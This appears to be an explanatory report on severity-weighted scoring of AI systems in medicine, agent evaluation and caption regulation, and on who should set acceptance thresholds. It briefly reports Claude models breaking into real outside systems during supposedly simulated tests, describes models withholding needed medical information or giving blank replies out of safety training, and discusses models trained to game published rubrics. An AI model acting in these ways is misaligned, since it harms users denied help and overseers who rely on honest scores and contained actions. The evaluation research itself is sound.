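Most AI benchmarks report a success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly. Like an error rate, it counts harmless and damaging failures equally. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated. A success rate would count such a run as a success if the model completed the exercise, and otherwise as one failure, no worse than a run in which the model gave up.

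Some newer evaluations, mostly in medicine, give errors different weights. They help people compare systems, but anyone deciding whether to deploy one still has to set the acceptance threshold.

### NOHARM

The medical benchmark NOHARM uses weights of 1, 8 and 24, which came from a search for stable rankings. Wu and colleagues took real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and rewrote 100 of them so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then chose ten changes to each case that shouldn't alter the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The 100 cases and 1,000 variants cover ten specialties.

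The researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases. From a panel of 29 physicians, three rated each action from 1 to 9, so the benchmark covers both the harm of doing the wrong thing and the harm of leaving out the right one:

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | Doctors should recommend it | Leaving it out | 1, 8 or 24 |
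| 4 to 6 | Experts are uncertain | Neither | One-third weighting |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Doctors should not recommend it | Recommending it | 1, 8 or 24 |

Requiring "severe" ratings to be unanimous stops one unusually worried physician from creating a 24-point error, but it can also hide a danger that only one physician noticed. An LLM judge then matches each system's advice to the list of actions. The judge agreed with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.78).

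Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that, but this is an easy standard to meet because a doctor without specialist advice would usually still do something.

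Wu and colleagues warn that these figures describe the selected cases and are not rates of real-world clinical events. Their judge was also strict, often counting an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors may not expect in a specialist's reply.

The 1,100 tasks also contain less information than 1,100 independent ones would, because a system tends to do about equally well on all versions of a case. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85. With that range, the design-effect formula used earlier for the Davis notes gives an effective sample size of only about 120 to 180 tasks.

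### The severity-weighted F1 score

NOHARM's main score combines two measures:

Precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all the listed actions recommended

Recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all the appropriate actions in the case

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Harmful recommendations lower precision and omissions lower recall. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1 (invented figures):

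| Advice | F1 with equal weights | Severity-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the 24-point action | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Leaves out both 1-point actions | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Includes all four, plus a harmful action worth 24 points | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Weighting correctly reverses the order of the first two. But the third piece of advice still scores 0.74, even though following it could severely harm the patient. The F1 score combines all the recommendations, so good ones can offset a dangerous one. Advice that names the right drug but a different dose also gets half credit, however dangerous the dose is. The share of cases with potential for severe harm is more useful for deciding whether to deploy.

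### Physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The plans scored higher on average when the physicians had access to AI.

Physicians with AI assistance still scored lower than leading models did on their own, partly because they left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. That result is calculated from the transcripts, and nobody has tested the approach in practice. The study also scored written plans against a list that rewards completeness, so it can't show whether patients would have done better.

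The result complicates the expected-loss rule, which accounts for the errors that human reviewers remove. Reviewers can also discard correct advice, and a hospital should count those losses too.

### Weights for importance

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, each with physician-written criteria for judging the reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that apply, divided by the total positive points available.

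In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding and has falling blood pressure. The reply earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It never told the user to call for emergency help, so it missed 10 points and received a 10-point penalty. It also missed 8 points for specific dosing. With 25 points possible, its score was (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12, which they raise to 0. *InclusionMed* (2026) applies that floor only to the final average in its tests on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, so a dangerous reply can pull the average down further.

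HealthBench weights each criterion by its importance to a good answer, which does not always match the harm a failure could do. *OPD Before RL* (2026) quotes some of the criteria for a question about neck pain from leaning over a phone. Posture advice earns 9 points, and a suggestion to text less earns 6. Failing to advise professional help if symptoms such as weakness or numbness appear loses 5. If these were the only criteria, a reply with both tips but no warning would score (9 + 6 − 5) / 15 = 0.67, while a reply with the posture advice and the warning but no texting tip would score 9 / 15 = 0.60.

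*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason why one point matters more than another. Physicians' agreement doesn't justify the weights, because physicians in HealthBench's own check judged only whether replies met each criterion (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026). The criteria can be faulty too. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), the main judge flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria for bundling several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid.

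*Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes WIMPE, a method for scoring long answers. A language model splits a reference answer into points and weights each one 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). A response's coverage score gives full, half or no credit for each point, and a separate score penalises contradictions. On eight of ten tasks, the coverage score matched GPT-4o's rankings of the responses better than any of five simpler metrics did, which is only indirect evidence that people would agree with the score.

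"Critical" in WIMPE means central to the reference answer. WIMPE's formulas would not penalize an invented drug allergy that didn't contradict any of the points in that answer.

### Weights for harm

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) grades harm directly in 60 medical scenarios. In most of them, safety training might make a model withhold needed information. Omissions score from 0 to 4 and harmful statements from 0 to 3. The omission score is multiplied by a weight from 1 to 4 for the scenario's clinical stakes.

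The six models ranked differently on the two kinds of harm. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average for harmful statements (0.09) but the second-highest for omissions (1.13), partly because 18 of its 125 graded responses were blank. A blank response contains no harmful statements, so a benchmark that ignored omissions would score it as perfectly safe. Mistral Large had the highest average for harmful statements (0.61) but the third-lowest for omissions (0.86). Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses, including its own, so small differences may not mean much.

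Gringras also found that one line in a rubric could hide most omissions. Under the rubric for a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, a reply that offered at least one practical way forward could score no higher than 1 for omission. In one scenario, a patient with a ten-day supply of an anxiety drug asked how to reduce the dose safely. A reply that refused to give a schedule but suggested other places to get help scored 0. Overall, Gemini gave 0 to 87% of the responses that Claude had graded 1 or higher. Two physicians using Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing the judge with a person wouldn't fix the problem.

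In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) used five language models to score 2,849 answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. They took the median score for each kind and combined the medians into a weighted total, with weights ranging from 0.25 for false or outdated information to 0.05 for damage to trust in evidence and expertise. An answer with the worst possible score for false information and 0 for everything else would total only 0.25. Because a low total can hide a serious problem, the method also flags any answer with a median of 0.4 or higher on any one kind of harm.

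It flagged 13.4% of answers to questions about patients written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but only 2.9% of answers about research abstracts. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had no physicians' grades to check these results against. The instructions to the judges also described scores up to 0.5 as "acceptable", so some flagged answers may be false alarms.

None of the five schemes sets an acceptance threshold for a system:

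| Scheme | What a heavier weight means | Cut-off, if any |
|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | More potential harm to the patient | None |
| HealthBench | More important to a good reply | None |
| WIMPE | More central to the reference answer | None |
| IatroBench | Higher clinical stakes | Limits on average harm in six control scenarios, used to test a hypothesis |
| No-Harm-Jury | A more important kind of harm | 0.4, which flags a single answer |

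Another health rubric comes closer to setting a limit on severe errors. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) weights its criteria almost equally but records critical failures separately, so good answers can't offset them.

### An acceptance specification for translated discharge instructions

An acceptance specification, written before testing, records what a system must achieve. Suppose a hospital wants AI to translate discharge instructions, which tell patients how to care for themselves at home, from English into Spanish. The details and numbers in this example are invented.

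| Step | The hospital's decision |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Instructions for adults leaving the surgical wards. A bilingual nurse checks each translation. Staff translators still handle children's instructions and consent forms. |
| 2. Unit of output | One patient's complete instructions, about 500 words, after the nurse's check. |
| 3. Error classes | **Critical:** following the text could kill or permanently injure the patient. For example, it leaves "once a day" in English, and *once* is Spanish for "eleven". **Major:** the patient could miss care or suffer avoidable pain, as when a Tuesday appointment becomes Thursday. **Minor:** the patient would still do the right thing, as with a misspelling. |
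| 4. Graders | Two medical translators work independently, without knowing who or what translated the text. A doctor settles disagreements about major and critical errors. |
| 5. Severe-error limits | Critical errors in fewer than 1 in 200 sets of instructions, with 95% confidence, and none in a separate high-risk test. |
| 6. Total score | No more than 8 points per 1,000 words, with 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Critical errors have their own limits and stay out of the total. |
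| 7. Sample | 950 ordinary sets with at most one critical error, plus 300 high-risk sets involving insulin, blood thinners or opioids. |
| 8. Comparator | Staff translators, whose work the same graders score. The AI process may have at most 1 point more per 1,000 words. |
| 9. Retesting | Both tests again, on new documents, whenever the vendor changes the model. Graders also check 50 sets a month, and any critical error halts use until staff find the cause. |

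The unit of evaluation is a whole set of instructions because each patient relies on only one set. Testing after the nurse's check measures what patients would receive, but the result holds only if nurses check as carefully in normal work. During the test, patients get the staff translators' versions.

To catch omissions, the graders first list every drug, dose, warning and appointment in the English text, then look for each one in the Spanish. The hospital also plants critical errors in some practice documents to see how many the graders find. If they find only 80%, the ordinary sample has to grow from 950 sets to about 1,190.

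The hospital compares the AI process with its staff translators only on total score, because critical errors are so rare that a sample of this size couldn't reliably show a small difference between the two. The fixed limit on critical errors is therefore important, and the hospital would have to defend it. In a year with 10,000 patients, a rate of 1 in 200 would mean 50 dangerous sets of instructions.

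Suppose the graders find 2,375 minor errors, 95 major ones and one critical one in the 950 ordinary sets, which contain 475,000 words. The system's score is (2,375 + 95 × 5) / 475 = 6 points per 1,000 words, compared with 5.5 for the staff translators. Even if each major error counted for 10 points, the score would be 7, still below the limit of 8. The system passes the ordinary test.

But one of the 300 high-risk sets has the wrong insulin dose, so the hospital doesn't deploy the system. It could ask the vendor to fix the fault, or leave instructions involving insulin to the staff translators. Either way, it needs a new high-risk sample, because almost any system would pass if the hospital could drop the cases the system failed.

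### Errors that are actions

AI agents can send messages, move money and delete files, so their errors can do damage before anyone reads the output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of which simulates airline customer service. An LLM judge looked for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a failure to verify a customer's identity. It graded the worst violation in each task as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The safety score is:

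Safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks

An agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average so that good performance elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. But within the safety score, frequent small violations can still count as much as a rare severe one, so an organisation deploying an agent would need a separate limit on high-severity violations.

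The grades need different definitions too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agents' failures by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. It describes its own ratings as illustrative, and they have no empirical validation. In a hospital's appointments office, such grades might look like this:

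| Agent's error (invented) | Can staff undo it? | Possible loss | Can a person stop it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reminder with the wrong date | Yes | Almost none | Yes, a clerk approves every message | Minor |
| Cancels the wrong patient's routine scan | Partly, by rebooking | A three-week delay | Only if someone reads the log that day | Major |
| Deletes the list of urgent referrals and its only backup | No | Hundreds of missed appointments | No | Critical |

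Whether an error can be reversed depends on the hospital as much as on the agent. Deleting the referral list would be only a nuisance if staff could restore it within minutes, so the hospital should test its backups before it grades the error. Some harm may remain even after an action is undone, as with the patient who waits three more weeks for a scan.

The possible loss has no natural upper limit, but grades stop at 1, so a mistaken payment of £1,000 looks the same as one of £1 million. Evaluators should therefore record the amount as well as the grade. The hospital can also cap the loss by limiting how much the agent may spend or how many records it may change at once.

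Human approval helps only if it comes before the action takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues say a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant whose work someone checks, but not for an agent that works alone and fails unpredictably. They recommend stricter requirements for more independent agents. They also suggest that organisations set minimum safety and consistency levels before moving an agent from a pilot to normal use, but don't say what those levels should be.

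Evaluation also has to cover the whole run, not just the final result. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades each run twice, once on the end result and once on failures along the way. An agent can pass on the end result and still make mistakes along the way, for example by repeating a command without checking whether the first attempt worked. If the command was a payment, the result would look fine if the first attempt had failed, but the hospital would have paid twice if it had succeeded.

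### Training against published weights

A common objection to publishing a scoring scheme is that developers will train their models to raise the score without making them safer. Researchers already use rubrics to train models. *OPD Before RL* studies reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, using rubrics that include HealthBench's criteria and weights. *Health-SCORE* (2026) also uses rubrics as rewards for health models and tests the trained models on HealthBench.

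The risk is greatest where a score leaves something out. NOHARM's physicians ignored financial costs, and a model can lose 24 points for omitting a vital test. Training on that score would encourage a model to recommend every plausible test, including expensive ones of little value. Gringras describes the opposite problem, in which a model learns to refuse because its training punishes harmful statements but hardly penalises omissions. His results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it.

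Evaluators can publish the weights and still keep most of the test cases secret. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept the other 70% private. To simulate cheating, they gave one model the public answers and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases but clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main evaluation showed that pattern.

Secret cases can expose memorised answers, but not a general habit of recommending too much, which could raise the score on both sets. To detect that habit, evaluators need to measure things the score doesn't reward, such as the cost of the recommended tests. Wu and colleagues found that penalising long replies barely changed the ranking, so length alone doesn't explain which models did best.

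A limit on severe errors is harder to exploit than a total score, because extra good advice can't offset a dangerous recommendation. But training can reward a model for making errors that graders miss as well as for avoiding errors. The hospital in the translation example should therefore retest its graders with newly planted errors whenever the vendor changes the model.

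## Who should set the weights and the thresholds

In the example of the translated discharge instructions, the hospital alone decided that a major error should count as much as five minor ones, and that just under 1 in 200 patients could receive a critical error. The patients who would follow the instructions had no say in either number. There is a good argument for giving them a say, but only in part of the decision.

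### The argument for involving the people affected

The argument has four premises:

1. A weight states how much of one harm is worth another.
2. That is a judgement of value.
3. The people who bear the harm have a claim to make that judgement.
4. Experts know better than they do what follows from an error.

If all four are true, experts should grade the errors and the people affected should help set the weights. A public body could then set a minimum that everyone has to meet.

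When a hospital uses a score to decide whether to accept an AI scribe, the weights determine which errors it will tolerate in exchange for fewer of another kind. This is true even if people chose the weights to make rankings stable or reflect editing time, rather than to compare harms.

The judgement is also partly factual. Suppose doctors estimate that one missing allergy in 50 leads to a serious reaction, and that half of all wrong appointment dates delay treatment by a month (invented figures). If a serious reaction is 100 times as bad as the delay, a missing allergy should weigh 0.02 × 100 / 0.5 = 4 times as much as a wrong date. If it is 1,000 times as bad, a missing allergy should weigh 40 times as much. Doctors can supply the 0.02 and the 0.5 and describe what a reaction is like, but they can't tell from their training whether a reaction is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as the delay.

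People who bear the harm have a claim to be heard when the weights and thresholds are set, but probably not to decide alone, because they face different harms and could reasonably want different weights. With AI-drafted clinical notes, for example, one patient may end up with a wrong dose in their record, while another may wait longer if doctors write every note by hand instead. The clinician who signs the note may have to answer for it.

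Experts usually know more about consequences, but not enough to justify leaving the weights to them. The hospital teams in Shebl and colleagues' study didn't think of missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. A deaf viewer may judge better than a hearing linguist whether a garbled word in a caption can be worked out. Canada has trained deaf and hard-of-hearing people as caption evaluators, so one person can have both the training and the experience of relying on captions.

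The case for a public minimum also depends on the people affected being unable to bargain or go elsewhere. A company that dislikes its translated manuals can change supplier, but a patient usually can't choose which scribe the hospital buys, and a viewer can't get different captions for the evening news.

### Caption rules with and without a number

Canada comes closest to this division of labour. Broadcasters and caption users' groups met in December 2015 and agreed to test the NER model, according to the *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024) from CAD-ASC, Canada's national association of the deaf. Their working group, which also included captioning companies and a captioning school, proposed the score of 98, and the regulator, the CRTC, made it binding. The CRTC also let the group decide how to word the error definitions, over one consultant's objection, because the group's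 members had worked through the definitions with evaluators.

Caption users gained a role in enforcement too. The Canadian Broadcast Standards Council, which oversees the certification of evaluators, planned an advisory panel made up of two people nominated by caption users, two nominated by broadcasters, and its own chair. The users' alliance warned that its members had struggled to take part in the working group when they couldn't afford to travel to meetings. The CRTC left the question of travel costs to the panel.

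Broadcasters still choose which programmes to score, although those that broadcast news must include one news programme a month. One captioning company wanted a random selection, so that broadcasters couldn't submit their best work. The CRTC refused because nobody had reported problems with the existing method. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the method works, since viewers have no easy way to find out whether the unscored programmes are worse.

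The regulator requires a score of 98 for live events in English on television, but its policy for online services (CRTC, 2026) requires captions for original live programmes without setting an accuracy score. One accessibility group had asked for 100%, while others wanted the television standards. One streaming service objected that nobody outside Canada uses the Canadian version of NER. The regulator found no consensus on the measure or the target, and too little information to impose the television rule, so it will monitor complaints and annual reports instead.

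In the UK, Ofcom declined to adopt the same number. Its *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024) describes a proposal for a minimum of 98% from GALMA, the research group of NER's creator. Ofcom, which had used 98% as a benchmark a decade earlier, replied that it lacked evidence about what accuracy UK broadcasters could achieve and measure across all types of programme.

UK broadcasters have to subtitle a set share of their programmes, and poor subtitles don't count towards it. Ofcom judges quality case by case, for example after a complaint, considering accuracy, timing, readability, presentation style and the description of sounds. It has proposed a similar approach for large streaming services in a draft code. They would have to subtitle at least 80% of their catalogues, and poor subtitles wouldn't count. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) on the draft closed in August.

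The US Federal Communications Commission also has standards without a pass mark. They cover accuracy, synchronicity, completeness and placement, as the CRTC summarises them.

A regulator that sets no minimum score can respond to a caption that misled viewers even if the programme would have scored 99. It can also consider problems that NER leaves out, such as delay. But viewers then have to notice the fault and complain, and neither they nor the broadcaster can be sure beforehand what the regulator will accept. The evidence for a threshold of exactly 98 is thin, so Ofcom had reason to hesitate. It could still have required broadcasters to publish their scores, which would have produced some of the evidence it lacked.

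### Translation contracts and the Ontario audit

Translation buyers and suppliers mostly set the weights and thresholds by contract. The European Parliament, for example, publishes its own multipliers for the translations it buys. This works well when the buyer will use the text, because a buyer who sets the threshold too loosely suffers the consequences. A supplier who finds it too strict can raise the price or refuse the job. Contracts work less well when someone else relies on the translation, as patients do with discharge instructions.

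AI scribes have the same problem, and Ontario shows how badly a buyer's weights can go wrong. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved scribes that doctors and hospitals could buy. It consulted the Ministry of Health, the agency Ontario Health and OntarioMD, which helps doctors use digital tools. None of these is a patients' organisation. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency scored the bids:

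| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, excluding bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security controls, assessments and audit reports | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Contract terms, note formats, pricing and other matters | 128 | 24% | 113 |
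| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

The scoring gave more weight to a vendor's presence in Ontario than to the accuracy of its notes. A vendor needed 371 points for approval, with no minimum for any criterion. One with zero for accuracy, security and bias could still have scored 407. One with no points for its presence in Ontario could have scored at most 371, so it would have needed full marks for everything else.

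The accuracy test used the same two simulated recordings for every vendor. Medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings and found errors from all 20 approved vendors. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, including "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

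These figures count the products that made an error, and two recordings are far too few to show how often each product makes one. A scribe that made no severe error in either note could still have a true rate as high as 78%, by the calculation used earlier for clean samples. The evaluators also didn't watch the vendors produce the notes. The vendors signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that they could have run the recordings several times. The products may also have changed since then. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports a caution that the results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that buyers need to test regularly.

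The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, cautions that the results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that buyers need to test regularly.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights and accepted the minimums, though in its reply it gave only security and privacy as reasons. A minimum for accuracy would matter more than a heavier weight. If accuracy had counted for 100 points instead of 20, with the pass mark still at 70%, a vendor with zero for accuracy could still have passed, scoring up to 510 out of 610 when it needed 427.

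Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that humans are still part of the process (CP24, 2026). But the scribes didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had checked each note. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into whether future contracts could require this.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified statements is more concerning than the hallucinations. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification. Better weights wouldn't have solved that problem, because changing the weights doesn't improve the evidence being scored.

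### Medical-device rules and the EU AI Act

Hospitals and vendors make most of the decisions about scribes because software that only records and summarises a visit often falls outside medical-device law. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, treats a scribe as a medical device if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment the clinician never mentioned, but not if it only transcribes.

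According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England told health services in April 2025 to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Registration makes a manufacturer answerable for its product, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

In the United States, by contrast, a proposed health department rule known as HTI-5 would drop the requirement that certified health record software give users information about how its AI tools were developed and tested. Hospitals could still ask vendors for this information, but small clinics have less power to insist on it.

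Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Such a threshold might be "severe errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes, with 95% confidence". Defining the threshold in advance stops a provider from loosening it after a bad result.

But the provider chooses the threshold. Technical standards may narrow the choice, and authorities can object that a threshold doesn't suit the purpose, but Article 9 gives patients no part in setting it. A scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk. The Act's original timetable applied the rule from August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December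 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### The case for and against each candidate

Developers know their systems' faults best and can test every new version before anyone else sees it, but they also profit when the system passes. A developer's threshold is useful as a promise that others can check, but it shouldn't be the only threshold.

A hospital or other buyer knows how it will use the output and how carefully its staff will check it. But the buyer may save money on a system whose errors harm someone else. Ontario's scoring shows that buyers may also have aims unrelated to quality, such as supporting local companies.

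Professional bodies could set a shared scheme so that each hospital doesn't have to invent its own. Their members understand the work and can recognise a dangerous note. But a scribe could also save those members an hour of typing, and they may be responsible for its mistakes. Either fact could affect how they set the weights.

Only a regulator can impose a standard on companies that would rather have none, so it is the natural choice to set the weights and thresholds on behalf of people who can't bargain. Its main weakness is that it is slow. Canada took more than five years to replace a caption rule that broadcasters had said they couldn't meet. The vendor of an AI scribe might replace its language model several times in that period.

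The people affected by errors know how much the errors harm them, and they have no product to sell. But they disagree, and the few who have the time and money to attend meetings may not represent the rest.

Dividing the work reduces several of these problems. For AI scribes, clinicians could grade the errors, and a paid panel of patients could compare examples to help set the weights. A health regulator could then set a limit on severe errors, specify the size of the test and require vendors to publish the results. Hospitals could still demand more. The regulator would have to start with a provisional limit, because nobody has yet measured how much harm scribes' errors cause. That seems better than waiting for a consensus that may never come, as long as the limit has a review date.

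### When the people affected disagree

Ofcom's research shows that users can disagree about what makes subtitles good. Most participants preferred subtitles that matched the speech word for word, especially people who also lip-read. Some people with learning disabilities, dyslexia or both sight and hearing loss wanted slower subtitles with fewer words, as did some whose first language is British Sign Language. Among user groups, the National Association of Deafened People wanted a delay of no more than three seconds, while the Royal National Institute for Deaf People thought accuracy might matter more than a short delay in news and government announcements.

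Averaging everyone's weights can hide the cost to a minority. Suppose 80% of viewers charge one point for each passage the captioner shortens, and the other 20% charge one point for each passage that goes by too fast to read. All of these figures are invented:

| Captions | Shortened passages | Too-fast passages | Penalty for the 80% | Penalty for the 20% | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
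| Word for word | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Lightly edited | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Heavily edited | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 9.8 |

The word-for-word captions have the best average, but the slower readers miss 12 passages. If the captions had to stay within six points for each group, only the lightly edited version would pass. The majority would then get worse captions than it could have had, so this rule also involves choosing whose interests count.

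Sometimes nobody has to choose between different groups' weights, because users can adjust the output themselves. Ofcom, for example, encourages on-demand services to let viewers slow down the programme and its subtitles. But every later reader of a clinical note relies on the same record, so the hospital could calculate the score with each group's weights and discuss only the cases where the weights change the verdict.

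### When the minimum becomes the target

A broadcaster that scores 98.1 gains nothing under Canada's rule by paying to reach 99. Ofcom calls its subtitling quotas "minimum standards only" and encourages broadcasters to exceed them, but they can ignore that encouragement without penalty.

Setting a very high minimum isn't an easy solution, as Canada's old verbatim rule showed. Ofcom wanted a delay target that broadcasters could realistically meet. Its earlier guidelines recommended a maximum delay of three seconds for live subtitles, and the new ones recommend an average of no more than 4.5 seconds. Ofcom chose that figure because it matched the best results of some broadcasters, so it reflects what the industry can do more than what viewers need.

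A target for the average delay also allows long delays on some programmes. A broadcaster could meet it with a two-second delay on half its live output and a seven-second delay on the other half. Viewers of the slower programmes would get little benefit from the faster ones.

Publishing the actual scores would give broadcasters and vendors a reason to do better than the minimum, since customers could compare their results. Selecting programmes or notes at random would make it harder to prepare only the ones that will be scored. A regulator can also raise the minimum as systems improve, and Ofcom says it will keep its delay target under review. If a regulator announces the timetable in advance, companies have a reason to improve before the new minimum takes effect.
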